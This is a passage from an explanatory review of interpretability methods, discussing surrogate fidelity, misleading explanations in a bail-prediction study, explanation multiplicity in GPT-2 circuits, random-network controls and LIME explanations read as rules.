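An open model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. The guess was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for random guessing. On the remaining questions it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict whether its guess would be right. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide the probabilities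 required for this method, so Chlenski and colleagues could not include them, and an auditor can't use the method to check whether an open model's explanations hold for them.

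## Can a surrogate with high fidelity still mislead?

Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate matches the network's outputs on one region. People often read a surrogate to learn something else, such as why the network is accurate or whether it uses a person's race. A surrogate that matches nearly every output can still lead them to the wrong answer.

### What the network adds

Eshbaugh measures how nearly linear a network is with a linearity score. Let g be the linear formula that has the lowest mean squared error against the network f. The score is

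λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

which is the R-squared of the best linear surrogate. A network that had learned the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4 scored −0.01. This curve is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat, as it is for |x|. The low score correctly warns that a linear surrogate is useless here.

A high score is easier to misread. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, and its linearity score was 0.92. The table shows how well three models predicted the true costs.

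| Model | R-squared on true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over linear regression lies in the part of its output that the surrogate misses. The linearity score of 0.92 is weak evidence that the surrogate captures any of this advantage. If the network's output were the true average cost for each kind of person, it would account for 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear formula would account for 78%. The linearity score would then be 0.78/0.87, or about 0.90, even though the surrogate would contain none of the network's advantage. The 0.92 should therefore be compared with about 0.90 rather than zero.

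The missing part doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than linear regression. If both formulas are least-squares fits to the same data, they differ only by the linear part of the network's errors. Without a linear pattern in those errors, the surrogate would equal the regression and score 0.78. Taken at face value, the drop to 0.67 implies that a linear correction would raise the network's own R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. That gain seems implausibly large, so some detail of the fitting or testing probably contributed to the drop. Eshbaugh gives no error bars for these figures. The main point still holds, because even a surrogate that equalled the regression would miss everything the network adds to it.

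A surrogate can also go from less accurate than the network to more accurate while its fidelity stays the same. Eshbaugh trained another network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution. The linearity score was about 0.65, indicating only moderate fidelity, both for unseen homes in this range and for the top 10% by income. The surrogate had a higher root mean squared error than the network in the middle range (0.72 versus 0.52) but a lower one in the top 10% (0.84 versus 0.93).

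One reply is that a surrogate is supposed to describe the network, not the world. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez distinguishes simple scientific models, which usually represent phenomena in the world, from surrogates, which represent another model. The reply is right when the goal is to understand the network. A regulator who wants to know how an insurer's network sets prices needs a surrogate that reproduces the network's mistakes, because customers pay for them. But a health economist who wants to know what drives medical costs would do better to fit a readable model to the costs themselves. And an engineer who wants to know why the network beats linear regression could fit a surrogate to the difference between their predictions, so that whatever the network and the regression have in common cancels out and can't inflate the fidelity score.

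### Different explanations with similar fidelity

If two features nearly always change together, a network can use one while its surrogate uses the other, and their outputs will still agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how this affects trust. Their model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, the two features that law students in a survey most wanted left out. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so Lakkaraju and Bastani could show some participants the model and others an explanation of it.

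They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself said yes, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. For two other explanations, which left out both features, the figures were 70% and 88%. All three explanations had fidelity between 97% and 99%, so fidelity was no help in identifying the misleading ones.

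About ten people saw each version, so the gap between 70% and 88% may be one or two people. The gap between 10% and 70% is too large to attribute to chance. It appeared even though the students were told in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. When the students gave their reasons, they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

The explanations without race and gender accurately described the model's outputs, but the students wrongly inferred that the model didn't use any feature the explanation left out. Lakkaraju and Bastani chose these explanations to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. It easily could, because methods that favour short formulas often keep only one of two correlated features.

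Several checks would help.

- **Let users ask their own questions.** Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the model with MUSE, which can build its regions from features the user chooses. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result is close to that for students who saw the model itself.
- **Change the feature and query the model.** If two records differ only in race and get different outputs, the model uses race, whatever the surrogate contains. If the outputs always match, the model may still use a stand-in, such as a postcode.
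- **Measure fidelity where the features disagree.** A surrogate that relies on a stand-in will make more errors on people for whom the stand-in is wrong.
- **Ask for all surrogates above a stated fidelity.** At a threshold of 97%, all three explanations in the study would qualify. Since one uses race and two do not, nobody could conclude from their fidelity that the model ignores race.

Listing every good surrogate is practical only for small classes of models. It takes less computation to fit the best surrogate that is allowed to use race and the best one that isn't, then report both. If their fidelity is nearly equal, fidelity can't settle whether the network uses race.

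Explanations can also conflict when nobody intends to mislead. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of completing sentences in which one named person gives something to another. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

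Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited the early layers and came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common credited the late layers and came from 28.5%.

Some of this disagreement is about size, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore contain information about the network, but an analyst's choice of settings still has a large effect. The study covers only one task and one small model.

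Mahale proposes a rule for companies that want to file such explanations with a regulator. At a tolerance of α, the most common statement must come from at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses. Even a lenient α of 0.2 requires 80% agreement, about twice what Mahale found. The rule tests only for consistency, so a statement could pass and still be wrong if all the methods shared a bias.

### Explanations of random networks

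In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

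Its proposed remedy is to treat every explanation as a statistical surrogate, fitted to answer questions about a network. The analyst has to state which questions count and how often each arises, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to penalise a wrong answer. The usual fitting objective covers only what the network outputs for a given input. This one also allows questions about interventions, such as what the output would be if we forced a certain unit to 1.

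The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. An analyst looks for a circuit by removing units, which means fixing them at 0.

| Units kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and we force A to 1 |
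|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the full network all give the same outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because the two single-unit circuits are equally small and A and B play identical roles in the network. An accurate report would say that either unit is enough. Forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 would rule out the circuit with only A. Only the full network then gives the correct output in every case.

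If some allowed explanation answers all the questions perfectly, asking more questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. But in a large network, researchers rarely know which interventions would distinguish the candidates. More ordinary inputs don't help, since A alone and B alone agree on all of them.

A similar ambiguity affects probes, simple models that predict a label from a network's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, and that their accuracy doesn't show which direction the network uses, if any.

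Comparison with random networks checks for a different error, that a method would have found something no matter what the network had learned.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Give the same network random weights and repeat the whole analysis. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

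A small p means random networks rarely do as well. The smallest possible p with 20 random networks is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 networks can be enough to get a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

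The third test used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained network was clearly better than the random ones by the final layers, so it had learned something about geography there. But a researcher who compared the final layers only with guessing would have credited them with information that was already in the embeddings.

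These results don't show that trained layers lack the information. A sentence's words reveal a lot about its sentiment and grammar, and random layers preserve much of that. Failing to find a difference between trained and random layers is also weak evidence that none exists, especially for sentiment, where the trained network's advantage appeared to grow in later layers.

Networks trained on other problems are useful controls, as are networks with random weights. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics and compares each one with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It counts a concept as learned only if the concept's score is above the 95th percentile of these controls. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time is a much weaker control because it destroys smoothness, so every smooth concept passed that test easily.

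When an ordinary surrogate fits a random network's outputs well, it describes that network accurately, so the fit is not a false discovery. OpenBox's formulas, for example, are exact even for an untrained ReLU network. Comparing with random networks matters when someone claims that a surrogate reveals what the network learned. If the same procedure finds an equally good "rule for detecting fraud" in random networks, the fit is not evidence that training produced that rule.

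### Reading LIME's explanations as rules

A surrogate can also mislead when people use it for something it was not designed to do. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) measured one such use in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. They wanted lenders to be able to explain decisions without revealing their whole model, and they included LIME as a comparison. For each application that a model labelled positive, such as a loan it would deny, LIME produced a few conditions, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The researchers then treated these conditions as a rule, predicting a positive label for anyone who met them.

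A false positive here is a person in the test data who satisfied an explanation but received a negative label from the model. By the usual definition, the false positive rate is the share of people with negative labels who are false positives. It was 19.78% for the FICO credit data, 15.71% for the German credit data and 3.33% for a loan data set. The loan data set had only 96 test cases, so its rate represents at most three people.

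The test is harsh on LIME. It turns LIME's local formula into a rule, which discards the formula's weights and the influence of every feature not listed. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they had to "coerce" LIME into this format. The test also pools explanations from many queries, so errors accumulate. If 20 explanations each wrongly covered a different 1% of the people with negative labels, the combined rate would be 20%. The model being explained was a set of rules with sharp boundaries, which a linear formula approximates badly, so the rates don't carry over to neural networks.

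The other methods in the comparison all had a rate of zero, but unlike LIME, they started from the rule the model had applied. They could only add conditions to that rule, so everyone they covered had to have a positive label.

The test is a fairer measure of what happens when people misread LIME. An applicant who learns that a lender rejected her for her low income and young age may well assume that the lender rejects everyone like her. That kind of assumption would often have been wrong on the FICO data. The figures are therefore good evidence against presenting LIME's output as a rule, but weak evidence about whether its weights are accurate near the applicant.

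An explanation with a false positive rate of zero can also mislead. Suppose a model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. Under the definition that Zhong and colleagues use, "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation, because the model rejects everyone it covers. A 19-year-old given this explanation could reasonably conclude that her age counted against her, even though the model would have rejected her at any age.
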